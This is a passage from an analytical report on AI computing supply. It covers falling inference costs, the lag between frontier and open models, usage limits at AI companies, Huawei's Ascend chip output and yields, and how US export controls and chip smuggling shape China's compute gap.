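Price is an imperfect guide to how many AIs the same chips can run, because it also falls when companies accept lower profits or sell at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall only five- to tenfold a year, and counts better hardware and competition among the causes as well as better algorithms. 80,000 Hours uses a more cautious figure for software gains, a little over threefold a year. Even at that rate, the gain is about sixfold in 19 months, so software does far more than the new chip to increase the number of users of existing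 capabilities.

Falling prices do much less to widen access to the newest capabilities. The price of a capability can't start to fall until somebody has built the first model that has it, and that model is often expensive. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, lets models do new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, and longer outputs use more computing power. *The Price of Progress* similarly found that progress at the frontier came largely from models that cost more to run.

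Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after that level first appears, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If a new capability costs 100 times what most people would pay, it would take 13 months to become affordable at the fast early rate, or about 21 months at the average rate.

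Measured lags are about as long or shorter. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports that the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of any size were about four months behind. Many of those need a server, so fewer people can run them at home.

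A one-year lag is tolerable if AI improves slowly. But in an 18-month takeoff, most of the change would happen within that lag, and the public would be using AI from before the takeoff while a few companies used something far more capable.

Lower costs do not necessarily end a shortage, because people use more AI as it gets cheaper. The June *Epoch Brief* reports that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Capacity was growing quickly too. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed one-year rises of 2.6-fold in computing power and 4.6-fold in the capacity to run agents, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

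### Usage limits, prices and reserved capacity

AI companies that run short of chips have to decide whom to serve first. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was out of GPUs, so it released its GPT-4.5 model first to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Developers could use it at 15 to 30 times the price of the earlier GPT-4o. A month later OpenAI limited how many images people could make. That summer Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers to its Claude models, partly because some users ran its coding tool around the clock. The company expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

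These limits were mild, making ordinary subscribers wait about a week for a new model or restricting only the heaviest users. GPT-4.5's price is also ambiguous evidence, since the model was very large and would have been expensive to run even with plentiful GPUs.

By June 2026 the shortage also affected companies that wanted to rent hardware. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) warned them to expect fewer available GPUs, longer waits for reserved capacity and less predictable prices. Micron had already sold all the HBM it could make that year.

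The companies with the best-known models don't control most of the world's AI computing power, but their share is growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If those rates continued, OpenAI's share would double in about two and a half years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In the same quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That is nearly twice what OpenAI had in total a year earlier, and Anthropic was one of the main buyers.

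A university or a small firm can't place orders like these, so in a shortage it buys the chips that large buyers leave or rents chips from them at the price they set. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* acknowledges the risk that AI could strengthen incumbents if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents.

The shortage may not last. Li and Bye calculate that at current prices, the hardware due by the end of 2027 could bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, even if only a fifth of it served customers. Leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will have to fall or chips will go unused, and smaller users would benefit from either.

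### Huawei's designs and China's factories

China is the clearest case of a country that can design AI chips but can't make enough of them. Its leading designer, Huawei, relies increasingly on SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, to make its Ascend chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, September 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't satisfy customers at home.

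Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It calculated the 2026 figure from how much memory Huawei could get.

| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
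| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors. The total of 1.5 million chips is more reliable, since it matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Those chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the computing power of about 23 million H100s, roughly 25 times as much.

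Yields at SMIC are not public, but Huawei's designs suggest that they are low. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei cut the die size to about 400 square millimetres for the 950, and Epoch AI thinks it did so to improve yield. To illustrate the effect, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. Under the simple yield formula, that means about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and yields of about 18% for the larger Ascend die and 35% for the smaller one. The smaller die would therefore give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

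Software makes the shortage worse. The AI developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and predicts that developers in China will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them. Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some.

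Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power its four main AI buildings could use. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. They estimated that the three buildings in operation held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, equal in computing power to 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The method can't show whether some racks are empty for lack of chips, because it assumes they are full.

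China has abundant electricity, and chip sales are a better guide to the whole country's computing power than one Horinger site. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Those equal about 690,000 H100s, while OpenAI alone had about 1.1 million in late 2025.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI works out to about 15 digital workers per H100. At that ratio, Horinger could run 1.2 million workers with GPT-5's abilities, Huawei's entire 2026 output could run about 13 million, and Nvidia's could run about 340 million. The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is probably wider than these figures suggest because Huawei's software gets less out of each chip.

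The shortage seems to have held back deployment more than capability. Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models, which were only about four months behind the frontier in June, even though Huawei produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. But those developers also use Nvidia chips, so their success doesn't show that Huawei's chips would have been enough.

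### Export controls or manufacturing difficulty

The United States restricts sales of HBM, advanced lithography machines and the best AI chips to China. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to these controls, and Huawei's earlier use of foreign parts supports that view. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had evaded the controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the HBM ban took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

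China can't quickly replace what it has lost because manufacturing is difficult. Its main memory maker, CXMT, used only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects a 20-fold increase to 100,000 a month by the end of 2028, but even then Huawei would be far behind. Advanced lithography is harder still. Chips made with EUV went on sale 13 years after ASML's first prototype EUV machines.

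But manufacturing difficulty would not have caused the shortage without export controls. Nvidia buys its wafers and memory in Taiwan and South Korea, and without the controls Huawei could do the same. Huawei probably wouldn't match Nvidia, because it would have to compete for TSMC's scarce capacity, but Chinese developers could also buy Nvidia's chips directly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The article argues for keeping the controls, but its numbers are consistent with Epoch AI's. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million would equal more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

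Smuggling already makes up part of the difference. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy 75,000 Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each, and together they would have more than twice Horinger's computing power. Smugglers probably charge more per chip, so the actual number of chips may be lower.

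The controls could also help Huawei in the long run. Developers who can't buy Nvidia chips have to make Ascend chips work, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software.

The main limit on Huawei's AI chip output is likely to shift from memory to lithography by 2028. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with Huawei, assuming Huawei has only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte should grow to ninefold, because TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC and Nvidia's packages are also improving. The total gap would still be about 100-fold. Better lithography would then help Huawei more than additional memory, but Epoch AI doesn't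 expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.
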